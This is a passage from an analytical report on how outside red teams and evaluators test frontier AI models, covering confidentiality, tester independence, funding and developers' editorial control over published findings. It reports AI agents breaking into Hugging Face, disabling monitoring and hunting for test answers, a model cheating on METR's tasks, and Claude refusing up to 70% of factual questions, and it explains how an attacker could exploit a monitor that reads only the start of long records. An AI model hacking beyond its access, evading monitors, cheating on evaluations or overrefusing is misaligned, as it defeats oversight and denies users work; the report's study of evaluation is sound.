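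Much of California's evidence against OpenAI seems to come from the company's disclosures. OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK reports that, according to the complaint, the company had made 27 such incidents public by the time of the suit. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) adds that the state cites two OpenAI publications. One reported that agents working inside the company could disable its monitoring, and the other that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. No court has tested the allegations, and the 80 or more incidents were not necessarily successful attacks.

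OpenAI is accused over both what it published and what it didn't. The state treats the lack of transparency as part of the wrongdoing, though a cautious lawyer might see the accusations about what was published as a reason to publish less. OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it has briefed the attorney general's office several times (Myrow, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*).

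Internal records may still become public. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that a fuller account could emerge through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents. Myrow cautions that the public may not see it if the parties settle before trial. Another 15 states have demanded that OpenAI preserve its records of the break-in.

### What testers keep from developers

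Testers also keep tests confidential, because a developer that obtains the questions can train the model on them, either deliberately or by accidentally including them in data collected from the internet. The score then no longer shows whether the model has the tested ability in general. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to protect their criteria against gaming.

A model can also look for the answers on its own. Hugging Face's investigators believe OpenAI's agents guessed that the site might host solutions to ExploitGym, the hacking test they were taking, and tried to get them instead of solving the problem. According to IBTimes UK, the only customer content they reached was five datasets that seemed connected to ExploitGym or another test, CyberGym. So testers may have to keep their answers out of the model's reach as well as the company's.

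A leaked test can lose most of its value as soon as a developer trains on it, but testers with enough time and money can write a new one. Classified knowledge, which includes much of what the US government knows about designing nuclear weapons, is harder to replace. An official with clearance who questions a model about weapon design may recognise that an answer is correct, but telling the developer which part is correct could reveal a classified fact to people without clearance. The official might only be able to say that the model needs stronger safeguards. The developer would then have to trust the official's judgment without being able to check it, which is often the public's position when developers make claims about their own models.

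### When the secret is also the evidence

The hardest disputes arise when the information a developer wants to protect also shows that its system is dangerous. A person who knew about earlier dealings with AI companies told Reuters that this overlap can lead to arguments and redactions. A developer can often protect parts of a finding without suppressing the rest.

Suppose a developer uses a monitor, a program that reads what its AI agents are doing and alerts staff to anything harmful. An outside red team stages 200 attempts by an agent to copy passwords, and the monitor misses 60. The testers want to publish the sentence "the monitor misses 30% of a class of harmful actions", but the developer objects that this is confidential.

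| Part of the finding | What it contains | Reason for secrecy | Who may see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | The monitor often fails to notice agents copying passwords | Security, until the developer repairs it | The developer and any regulator at once; the public after a fixed delay at most |
| Number | 60 misses in 200 attempts | No separate reason | The same people as the conclusion |
| Method | How the testers staged the attempts and judged the results | None for an outline; the full set of attempts is the testers' own secret | The public gets the outline; the developer gets only some of the attempts |
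| Examples | Records of the 60 missed attempts | Security, and personal data if the records contain any | The developer's engineers and any regulator; the public may get edited examples after the repair |
| System design | What the monitor reads, with its instructions and settings | Trade secrecy and security | Testers who need it, under an NDA, and any regulator |

Knowing the monitor's 30% miss rate doesn't help attackers much. If misses were independent, an attacker who needed three actions to go unnoticed would succeed only 2.7% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). If the monitor always misses the same trick, an attacker who knows the trick will nearly always succeed, whatever the overall miss rate. Attackers could learn the trick from the examples of misses, but not from the miss rate.

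The 30% miss rate matters a lot to customers and regulators. With 200 attempts, the true rate for attempts of this kind probably lies between about 24% and 37%, so the monitor has a serious weakness. The developer would also have trouble defending the rate as a trade secret, for much the same reason as the airbag manufacturers. Knowing it won't help a competitor build a better monitor. But a competitor could quote it in a sales pitch, and the developer's lawyers might argue that this gives the secret economic value.

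The developer needs to see some of the staged attempts in order to repair the monitor, but if it gets all 200, its engineers can adjust the monitor to catch only those. The testers could hand over 100 and use the rest to check whether the repaired monitor catches attempts the engineers haven't seen.

The system design is the hardest part to divide into public and confidential details. Suppose the monitor misses these actions because, to save money, it reads only the beginning of each long record. A competitor might want to copy the shortcut, and an attacker would put the harmful step at the end. But the shortcut also causes the failure, and someone deciding whether to trust the monitor needs to know that more training won't fix it. The testers could say publicly that a deliberate design choice causes the misses, without saying which one, but readers would then have to take their word for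 it. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting part of a testing team see the most sensitive details on site under a strict NDA, and giving the full report to the company's board and in some cases to regulators. People other than the testers and the company's managers could then check whether the public version was fair.

One way to tell whether a developer is protecting a secret or hiding an unwelcome result is to ask whether it would have published a favourable one. If it would have reported in its system card that the monitor missed only 1 attempt in 200, it doesn't regard the miss rate as a secret and is objecting to the result. Judges reason similarly about privilege. According to Eichen and colleagues, a company that discloses only the favourable part of a report is more likely to lose the privilege over the rest.

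The comparison is not quite fair on security, because learning that a monitor is weak helps attackers more than learning that it is strong. A developer can therefore have a good-faith reason to withhold a bad result and publish a good one. But that reason expires once the developer has repaired the monitor, so it justifies a delay with a fixed end rather than permanent deletion.

A developer could also avoid the comparison by never publishing miss rates, good or bad. It should then have to explain who could use the disputed sentence, and for what. If a competitor could copy something or an attacker could exploit it, the testers can remove the detail that makes this possible and keep the rest. If the only danger is that customers, regulators or investors would think less of the company, the developer is hiding an unwelcome result. The temptation to hide such results is likely to grow, since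 Reuters describes the companies as seeking trillion-dollar valuations in possible stock market listings.

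## Does it matter who employs, chooses and pays the testers?

Testers who depend on a developer can write a report that is too favourable without hiding or inventing anything. Red teaming involves many small decisions with no single right answer, and a tester can make each one honestly and still lean towards the result that suits the developer. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites research by Bazerman and others suggesting that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial when they are deeply involved in a client's interests.

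### How results can lean without a lie

The choice of questions probably matters most, because a report can't describe failures that nobody looked for. A company that has spent months training a model to refuse questions about pathogens will naturally want testers to try such questions. The model passes a real test, but nobody finds out how it responds to a suicidal teenager. A short deadline also limits what testers find. A team with five days will try the attacks it already knows, and can then truthfully write that it found no serious flaw.

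Choosing when to stop testing can bias results more subtly. Rechecking a surprising result is good practice, but a team that rechecks only unwelcome results can miss more dangers. Suppose a test correctly flags a dangerous model 80% of the time. The team accepts a reassuring result, but after an alarming one it suspects a mistake, reruns the test, and reports a danger only if the second result is also alarming. If the runs are independent, the chance of reporting the danger falls to 64% (0.8 × 0.8).

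Someone also has to grade the model's answers. If the model gives a plan for a cyberattack with one step missing, the grader has to decide whether the plan would have helped an attacker, and a grader who likes the company may be a little more likely to say it wouldn't.

Rehiring can bias results even if no tester changes their behaviour. A developer might start with ten firms, some strict and some lenient, and keep the ones it finds easy to work with. After a few releases, most of the remaining firms would be lenient, even though nobody had asked them to be and each may sincerely believe its own reports.

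### Employees, contractors and unpaid nonprofits

Employees depend on the developer for their salary, and often own shares that could lose value if a release is delayed. They also work with the people whose product they are criticising. They don't have to win a new contract for each model, so pressure is more likely to come through deadlines, promotions and definitions of "dangerous" that their managers have approved.

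An employee who thinks the company has played down a finding may not be free to say so publicly. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, that its confidentiality clauses could restrict some public disclosures. The clauses exempt disclosures inside the company and to regulators.

The main problem for contractors is that they depend on developers for their next contract. A specialist firm has few possible customers, because only a few companies build the most capable models. Apollo Research, for instance, recently tested models for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Having three clients makes it less dependent on each, but it couldn't easily replace one it had offended. Some contractors also have other business with a developer, as the consultancy Accenture has with Anthropic.

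A nonprofit that refuses payment still needs access to developers' models. A developer can stop inviting it back without breaking a contract or giving a reason, and an organisation set up to test the newest models can't do much without them. It may therefore soften a criticism to protect its access, just as a contractor might to protect its income. But having its own money lets it turn work down. According to OpenAI, METR, a nonprofit evaluator, chose not to test GPT-5.5 directly because it had limited capacity and was already working on a longer assessment with the company. A firm that needed the fee might have found it harder to refuse.

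### An experiment with pollution auditors

The best experimental evidence comes from outside AI. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories likely to pollute heavily must have a yearly environmental audit, and they normally choose and pay the auditor themselves. The rules looked strict. A court had required auditors to have technical qualifications, limited each team to 15 factories a year, and barred firms from auditing the same factory for more than three years in a row. An auditor caught filing an inaccurate report could lose its certificate.

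Even so, Duflo and colleagues found that factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) for an audit, well below their estimate of the cost of taking and analysing all the required samples. Some auditors were presumably not taking all of them. A factory could look for a lenient auditor, and auditors known to be lenient would get more work.

The researchers and the state's pollution regulator ran a two-year experiment with all 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions. They randomly assigned about half of the factories to a new system:

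- The researchers chose each factory's auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work properly and make a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks, without warning. The researchers call these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The more accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

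Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported that pollution was within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention than a suspiciously clean result. The new system reduced these false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. The improvement held when Duflo and colleagues compared the work of the same audit firms under both systems at once, so the new system changed how auditors behaved and didn't just attract more honest ones.

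Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average (a standard deviation measures how much readings typically vary). The dirtiest factories made the largest cuts. They also had the most to lose from an accurate report, because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit. Those penalties included cutting off a factory's electricity.

The treated factories got all four changes together, so the experiment can't show which mattered most. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes support one another. Without back-checks, an auditor could keep the higher fee and still take a bribe. Without random assignment, lenient auditors would still win repeat business, and without an adequate fee, even an independent auditor might skip the sampling. They also found some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy made a further difference in the second year.

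### Would the same reforms work for AI?

Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other industries. Back-checks are the hardest part to copy in red teaming. Two engineers measuring the same chimney should get similar numbers, but two good red teams given the same model may find completely different flaws without either report being false. A second team could repeat a narrow measurement, such as how often a monitor misses a known type of attack, but it couldn't easily check the first team's claim to have found nothing else.

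A funder could instead test the testers. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical paper by Rahman (2012), which proposes that an employer secretly change something at random and see whether the inspector reports it. In AI, a funder could occasionally give a red team a model with a planted flaw, much as Marks and Treutlein hid an objective in the model for their auditing game. A team that missed the flaw might be lenient or unskilled, and the funder would want to know in either case. The method works only if planted flaws resemble natural ones, and nobody can be sure that they do.

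Random assignment would need adapting too. Gujarat had 42 participating audit firms in the first year, all qualified to do the same job. AI testers are fewer and more specialised. SecureBio tests biological abilities and Irregular concentrates on cybersecurity, so choosing between them at random would make little sense. But someone other than the developer could still choose the testers and decide whether to rehire them.

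The size of the effect in Gujarat is a poor guide to AI testing, because the auditors in Gujarat seem to have made up many of their readings. I expect fabrication to be rarer among researchers whose careers depend on their reputation.

Credit ratings may be a closer comparison because, like a red team's verdict, they are judgements made under uncertainty. Duflo and colleagues cite Strobl and Xia (2011), who studied companies rated by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business at stake.

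Better reports also won't make a model safer unless somebody acts on them. Factories cleaned up because a regulator could punish them, but a developer has less reason to act if it can release its model whatever the testers find.

### What developers disclose about their testers

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded nine AI companies on evidence collected up to June 3, 2026, including a survey that five of them answered. A panel of independent experts gave no company more than a C+ on risk assessment, which covers both internal and external testing. Several companies had hired outsiders to test their models, but the institute found no company that mentioned hiring outsiders to check its own tests of dangerous abilities.

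The table shows what the five companies disclosed about testing before release.

| Developer and model | Outside testers named | Financial ties | Longest continuous access | Before or after broad use inside the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | UK AI Security Institute | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | American and British government institutes, Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular, Gray Swan, FAR.AI | None with the government institutes; offers to pay outside assessors | Between two and three weeks | After |
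| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis | Pays testers | Between two and three weeks | Not stated |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular, Scale AI, Handshake AI, Deloitte, Faculty AI, Frontier Design | Not stated | Not stated | Before |
| Z.ai, GLM-5 | None | None | None | Not applicable |

A long list of testers doesn't mean they are independent. Meta named eight organisations but disclosed nothing about its ties to them. Anthropic named only a government institute, which doesn't need Anthropic's business. OpenAI gave the most detail, with one list of testers that had no financial ties to it and another of testers that had no material commercial dependence on it. METR and the two government institutes were on both lists, while Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular were on neither.

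The Future of Life Institute considers OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's testers less independent because the companies pay them, and it criticises other companies for disclosing too little. These judgements seem fair, but they don't show that payment changed a finding. The institute also had to trust the companies' answers.

OpenAI's answer about timing may matter more than its answers about money. Its outside testers finished after staff across the company had started using GPT-5.5, and even a completely independent tester can't prevent harm from internal use that has already begun.

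Testing time became a public issue in April 2025, when the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for testing its newest models from months to days. In a Future of Life Institute survey that year, OpenAI said the longest continuous access it gave any outside tester to o3, one of those models, was more than two weeks. Both accounts could be true, since the survey asked only about the tester with the longest access. A year later OpenAI gave the same answer for GPT-5.5. Two weeks is still shorter than the 20 business days in the European code of practice, and the answers don't show that testing periods have grown as models have become more capable.

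### When two rivals tested each other

A competitor has the skills to test a model and doesn't need the developer's money. In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own internal safety tests on each other's public models. Each company relaxed some of its filters for the other's tests, and both published their results on the same day in August.

Neither company simply declared its own models the best. For Anthropic, Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) reported in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini behaved as well as Anthropic's own models or better overall. They found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing to help with clearly harmful requests, such as planning terrorist attacks, often after just a direct request. They saw some sycophancy in every model and considered it a problem in all but o3.

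OpenAI (2025) found that Anthropic's Claude models followed a developer's instructions well when a user tried to override them. The Claude models resisted jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safety training) less well than o3 and o4-mini. On tests of factual accuracy, they refused to answer up to 70% of the questions, which avoided errors but made them less useful.

The exercise also shows how hard it is to choose fair questions. For one test, OpenAI reused conversations its red teamers had developed by attacking OpenAI's own models. Claude did better than o3, which OpenAI acknowledged was to be expected because the attacks targeted its own models' weaknesses. In a jailbreaking test, Claude at first seemed to do worse than o3, but the gap disappeared once OpenAI allowed for mistakes by the program that graded the answers. A tester who was less patient or more eager to win could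 have published the first score.

Anthropic used one version of Claude to hold most of the test conversations and another to grade them. It usually hid the tested model's identity from the grader. This reduces the risk of favouritism, but the grader could still prefer answers in Claude's style.

Rivals that test each other's models have their own conflicts of interest. Anthropic and OpenAI would each gain customers if the other looked unsafe, but each also knew that the other was about to publish a report on its models, which may have made them more polite. They exchanged results before publication to avoid misunderstandings. Because neither would want to show a competitor its secrets, they tested only models that were already on sale. Anthropic couldn't run tests that depended on reading the private reasoning of OpenAI's models.

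Bowman and colleagues expect such exercises to remain a small part of Anthropic's testing, because they take a lot of organising. They think publishing tests for anyone to use may be easier to do on a large scale.

### Who could pay instead?

The simplest arrangement is for the developer to pay a fee that doesn't depend on the findings. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both say they do this. A fixed fee removes the most direct incentive to favor the developer, but testers may still do so in the hope of another contract. A developer could reduce that problem by committing to several rounds of testing in advance, so that a tester couldn't lose the second round by writing a harsh first report.

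Some programmes pay testers only if they find a flaw. OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person to find a single jailbreak that got GPT-5.5 to answer all five of the company's questions about biological risks. This gives testers a strong reason to be critical, but OpenAI chose the questions, and testers can work for weeks without pay if they find no such jailbreak.

Developers can also provide free access and computing. OpenAI gives all its outside assessors credits for using its models. It doesn't consider the credits a financial incentive, because the assessors mainly spend them on the tests. That is reasonable, since few nonprofits would want to pay a developer for access to test its models. But the developer decides how many credits to give, and so how much testing the assessors can do.

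A nonprofit with enough money from donors can plan its work without selling evaluations to developers. But donors have interests too. Someone worried mainly about AI causing a catastrophe will probably pay for tests of catastrophic risks and not for tests of whether a chatbot gives bad medical advice. A donor may also own shares in an AI company. Donor funding also doesn't oblige a developer to give testers access to its systems.

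Under a pooled levy, every large developer would pay into a fund, perhaps in proportion to its revenue, and an independent body would choose and pay the testers. This option is the closest to the Gujarat system, although that experiment used money raised for the study, so it didn't test a levy. A developer couldn't punish a critical tester by withholding payment. But it could still make access slow or awkward, and if the companies controlled the fund, testers would depend on the industry instead of on one client. People would also disagree about whether small developers should pay, and someone would have to make the large ones pay.

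### The case for a strong internal team

Independent testers aren't much use without skill, and few people have the skill to test the most capable models. METR's limited capacity was one reason it didn't test GPT-5.5 directly, and the same few firms appear on several developers' lists of outside testers. Many of the people who know the most about a model work for the company that built it.

Even expert outsiders can struggle to test an unfamiliar model. In the 2025 exercise, Anthropic tested whether models could secretly carry out a harmful task alongside an ordinary one. Claude models succeeded more often than OpenAI's, but Bowman and colleagues attribute most of the difference to Anthropic's software, which didn't preserve the OpenAI models' hidden reasoning from one step to the next. The OpenAI models may therefore have looked less dangerous than they were. Anthropic noticed and reported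 the problem, but a weaker team might have missed it and given false reassurance.

An internal team can also be more critical than its employer would like, if it doesn't answer to the people selling the product. Duflo and colleagues cite Griffin and Tang (2011), who compared two teams at one credit rating agency, one that issued ratings of complex debt and one that monitored those ratings afterwards. The monitoring team was more accurate, and it was further from the business side.

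An AI developer could try something similar by having its red team report directly to the board, with a budget that product managers can't cut and the right to record its disagreements. With full access and months to work, such a team would probably find more than an outside firm with two weeks and an ordinary account.

For now, the necessary authority often seems to be missing. According to the Future of Life Institute's reviewers, OpenAI's leadership can override its internal safety advisory group, and Meta's safety framework gives the board no power over model releases. The institute also says it is unclear which body inside Google DeepMind could stop a release that its executives want. A board also has its own reasons to want a release, so even a well-protected internal team would need an outsider to confirm that the board had heard its objections.

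## Who decides what an outside red team may publish?

The developer usually reads an outside red team's draft before publication. Depending on the contract, the developer may be able to suggest corrections, delete passages or stop publication. Testers agree to these terms before they start work, when they still know little about what they will want to publish.

Some early testers had no right to publish their findings. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains that METR did its first work on GPT-4 and Claude under a nondisclosure agreement, had no right to share what it found outside the companies, and should not be described as having "audited" the models. METR has since obtained better terms from several companies. It usually describes those terms in its reports, so its cases are among the best documented.

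### From the contract to the published report

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from the company's contracts with outside assessors. The assessors sign an NDA and agree to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing. OpenAI says it reviews their drafts for confidentiality and factual accuracy.

What an outside red team may publish depends largely on what its contract counts as confidential. In OpenAI's excerpts, this includes what assessors learn about the company, the work they produce and the terms of the contract itself. It also includes the output of any model version that OpenAI hasn't released by the time the assessors want to publish. Releasing the finished model lifts that last restriction for its output, but OpenAI may never release the early checkpoints or the versions without safeguards. One excerpt ends the duty of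 secrecy after two years, except for trade secrets, but by then the model may be obsolete.

After the tests, the red team often gives the developer a full private report and writes a shorter one for the public. The developer points out errors and marks the passages it wants removed. The testers can agree, object, or suggest vaguer wording that still makes the point. If the two sides can't agree, the outcome depends on the contract.

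The published report may then carry a redaction statement on whether anything important to its conclusions is missing. A list of what is missing makes the statement more useful, because readers then know what to ask about. After METR published its evaluation of GPT-5, Lucas Sato listed the redactions: details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report to OpenAI. He said that none of them affected the conclusions, though readers can't check that.

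### Checking facts, removing secrets and approving the text

Suppose testers want to report that a monitor missed 60 of 200 staged attempts to copy passwords. If the developer has only the right to check facts, it can argue that ten of the attempts never ran properly, but the testers decide whether to change the number. If it has the right to remove secrets, it can delete the monitor's settings, but not the number of misses unless that is also secret. If it has the right to approve the text, it can block the whole report just because it dislikes the tone.

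If an agreement defines confidential information broadly, a company's right to remove secrets can come close to a right to approve what the red team publishes. If the agents in this example ran on an unreleased model, OpenAI's 2025 terms would probably make all 200 results confidential. OpenAI wouldn't have to show that the results could help a competitor or an attacker.

Comments can change a report even when the testers are free to ignore them. If the testers agree to twenty small changes in wording, the report can become noticeably milder while keeping all its facts.

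### A report that the companies couldn't veto

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed whether AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start operating without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and answered questions about how it used and monitored them. METR wrote each company a private report, and the company then decided which of its non-public information METR could publish.

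None of the four companies could veto the public report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication and made minor edits in response to their comments. But a company could leave the project without METR telling anyone, as long as it had not yet approved the use of its information. Readers therefore can't know whether a fifth company took part and left.

METR acknowledged other concessions. It noted a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, so it left out some interesting supporting details without a note. It had a "relatively high bar" for contesting redactions. It sometimes omitted unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR stands by its conclusions and says it made these choices partly because it needs good working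 relationships with developers.

Leaving out a claim that testers can't defend is ordinary caution, but avoiding comparisons is worse for the public, because a customer or regulator looking at four companies would want to know which was the most careful.

### A report that needed OpenAI's approval

METR's next evaluation for OpenAI, in June 2026, had stricter terms. METR worked under a standard NDA, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post. OpenAI let METR test the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual safeguards. It also let METR read the model's raw chain of thought.

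A right of approval doesn't always lead to a flattering report. OpenAI approved the post, in which METR reported detecting more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR also reported that the cheating made it impossible to measure reliably how long a task the model could complete. Its estimate was about 11 hours if it counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success.

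According to METR, it and OpenAI had an informal understanding that OpenAI was checking for confidential information, not approving conclusions about risk. METR says the review didn't change its conclusions or tone. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion that depended on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". METR thinks it is reasonable for developers to check for accidental leaks, and useful to try outside evaluations before anyone sets up a formal oversight relationship.

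The informal understanding seems to have worked, though nobody has tested it with a finding that could delay a major release. A developer facing such a delay would have much more reason to rely on its legal rights instead.

### The Hugging Face investigation

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined the July break-in at Hugging Face. Two METR employees, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, worked on OpenAI's premises with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. They reached an agreement with OpenAI on July 29 and published on August 26.

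OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from June 26 to July 13, and almost all the records the investigators read were from July 7 or later. The agreement listed seven questions. Six resembled ones METR had earlier proposed for such investigations. OpenAI asked for the seventh, about whether the hacking test had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The investigators agreed not to assess whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced it, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, or how well the company was handling its own investigation.

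OpenAI first planned for the investigators to spend two days on site, then invited them back for two days in early August and two more in mid-August, for six in all. On the first two visits, they had about 285 transcripts of the agents' work, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators noted in a second draft that the data were incomplete, OpenAI gave them a broader set of 1,196 transcripts that overlapped with the first.

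The late transcripts improved the report. The investigators had thought one recurring term was the name of a project phase, and learned only on the third visit that it was the name of an agent, usually one that had done much of the organising. They estimate that the agents in the final set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages. They also had the contents of the agents' main message board and interviewed nine OpenAI researchers.

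They couldn't run experiments on the model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated it and said its own researchers couldn't use it either. There was also far too much material for three people to read, so they had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of it, although about 5% of the agents in the attack were copies of that model. The analysis contained mistakes that they didn't notice for some time, and they couldn't rule out that it was deliberately misleading.

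METR took no payment, but it used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could redact any non-public information, and it allowed only 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning. METR's private report had more than 100, so METR paraphrased some of the others and marked the paraphrases. METR also revised the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after comments from OpenAI.

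METR states at the top of its report that, except where the report indicates otherwise, OpenAI "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions". This is reassuring about the seven questions, but it doesn't cover information that matters only to other questions. For instance, OpenAI removed some information about how it had trained and used the main model, and METR noted the removal in the text. That information might matter a lot to someone asking why the model misbehaved, but the agreed scope of the investigation excluded that question. A narrow scope makes it easier to say truthfully that nothing important is missing.

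The table compares these three cases with OpenAI's general terms.

| Case | Access | Time | Payment | Company's rights | What readers learned about the terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's terms for assessors, November 2025 | Models meant for release; early checkpoints, chains of thought and versions without safeguards if a test needs them | Not stated | Offered to all assessors, whatever they find | Approve publications in writing | Excerpts from contracts |
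| Report on four companies, May 2026 | Most capable internal models, raw chains of thought, non-public information | Assessment covered February 16 to March 16 | No fee | Redact non-public information or leave silently, but not approve the report | A redaction statement and an account of METR's concessions |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | Final and "railfree" versions, raw chain of thought, answers to a questionnaire | Not stated | No fee | Approve the post | A note that OpenAI could have blocked some conclusions |
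| Hugging Face investigation, August 2026 | About 1,300 transcripts, the main message board and nine researchers, but not the main model | Six days over three visits | No fee; about $400,000 in free model use | Redact non-public information | A redaction statement, notes on particular redactions and an account of the limits |

The entries on payment reflect METR's general policy. According to its *Featured Research*, METR doesn't accept compensation for this work, though companies have given it access to their models and let it use them for free.

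### Was the investigation independent?

Critics argued that the Hugging Face terms gave OpenAI too much control for the investigation to be called independent. OpenAI chose the dates, agreed to only seven questions, supplied the transcripts and could delete parts of the report. It could also tell the public that outsiders had investigated, and could decline to invite the same people after the next incident. Some critics thought the investigators should have publicly withdrawn when they realised that the behaviour had begun before the period they were examining.

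The investigators replied to part of this in the report itself, saying that OpenAI had been forthcoming, supplied more data when asked, and set an "excellent precedent" by letting outsiders in while its own inquiry was still under way. They stood by their substantive conclusions. But METR also acknowledged worrying that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and said that this worry had affected its judgment calls in drafting, editing and redaction.

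The critics are right that OpenAI had more control than a company under investigation should have. An aviation authority doesn't let an airline choose which hours of a crash its investigators may examine. But withdrawing in July would probably have left the public with only OpenAI's account. Writing down what was missing also seems to have got the investigators more data, since OpenAI supplied the larger set of transcripts after they pointed out the gaps.

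Readers can allow for the missing month because the report identifies it. The admission about judgment calls is harder to weigh, because readers can't tell which sentences would have been more critical if METR had been less concerned about being invited back.

### What silent redactions do to a clean report

A simple example shows how useful a redaction statement can be. Suppose outside red teams carry out 100 assessments and find a serious problem in 20 of them, and the developers remove half of those findings without leaving a trace. Ten reports then disclose a problem and 90 look clean, including the 10 whose findings were removed. A reader of a clean-looking report has an 11% chance (10 ÷ 90) of being misled.

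Now suppose testers must declare every important redaction, though they can't reveal what they removed. The same ten findings are still removed, but ten reports now carry a warning. Readers can trust the 80 reports that show neither a problem nor a warning.

| Rule | Reports disclosing a problem | Reports declaring a redaction | Clean-looking reports | Clean-looking reports hiding a problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
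| Developers can remove findings silently | 10 | 0 | 90 | 10 (11%) |
| Testers declare every important redaction | 10 | 10 | 80 | 0 |
| Testers wrongly treat two of the ten redactions as unimportant | 10 | 8 | 82 | 2 (2.4%) |
| Developers can't redact silently, but can withdraw silently | 10 | 0 | 80 | 0 |

In the last row, the developers withdraw from the ten assessments whose findings they would otherwise have removed, so those reports never appear. Each clean report is accurate, but the public sees problems in only 10 of 90 reports (11%), when the true figure is 20 of 100 (20%). A public list of every assessment that starts would show that ten reports are missing.

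The example assumes that testers find every serious problem and raise no false alarms. Real testers miss things, so some clean reports would be wrong under any of these rules. The example also assumes that testers declare redactions honestly and that developers remove half of the bad findings, a figure I chose only for illustration. If developers silently removed all 20, every report would look clean, and readers would learn nothing from a clean report.

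Developers also have legitimate secrets. If they made important but innocent redactions in 16 of the 80 clean reports, 26 reports would carry a warning, and only 10 of those (38%) would omit a serious problem. A reader who assumed the worst about every declared redaction would usually be wrong. Stating what kind of information was removed would help, since removing details of a model's architecture is less suspicious than removing a test result.

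### The dispute over editorial control

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI said that assessors should have "editorial independence". But in October, Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Two people familiar with the talks said the companies were still asking for strict editorial control as recently as October 5. By October 8, one person said, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have moved on.

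Anthropic told Reuters that this description didn't fit all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and publications. It reserved the right to comment on and approve reports from new firms while the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

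The sources were anonymous and the talks were changing quickly, so it is hard to say exactly what either company demanded. Earlier cases suggest that OpenAI's practice had varied. In June its lawyers had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol, and in a summer pilot of its monitoring system, evaluators could not independently disclose redactions, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Anthropic's condition for new firms is also a problem, because firms without a reputation are the most likely to accept changes they dislike.

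Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that without agreed standards, companies could use their control over access to influence what evaluators report. More than 200 researchers had signed a letter calling for evaluators to have control over their findings and protection from retaliation. The White House accord that Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies signed in September calls for independent evaluation but does not specify how it should work. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a lopsided relationship in which evaluators have no uniform rules.

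On October 15, Anthropic announced terms closer to what Amodei had promised. METR could publish without prior approval, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic could redact only limited kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and certain details of a model's architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic відкрила шістьом дослідникам METR доступ рівня співробітників*, relaying a TechCrunch report, adds that METR may describe the redactions and say whether it thinks they are justified. Evaluators at the lowest of Anthropic's three levels of access, including SecureBio, still need permission to publish.

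The older terms still applied to work already under way. On October 20, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could veto their review or redact any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and they say their conclusions stayed the same. Earlier in the year, under a similar arrangement, METR (2026) published its opinion that another part of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion.

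### When the developer removes most of the evidence

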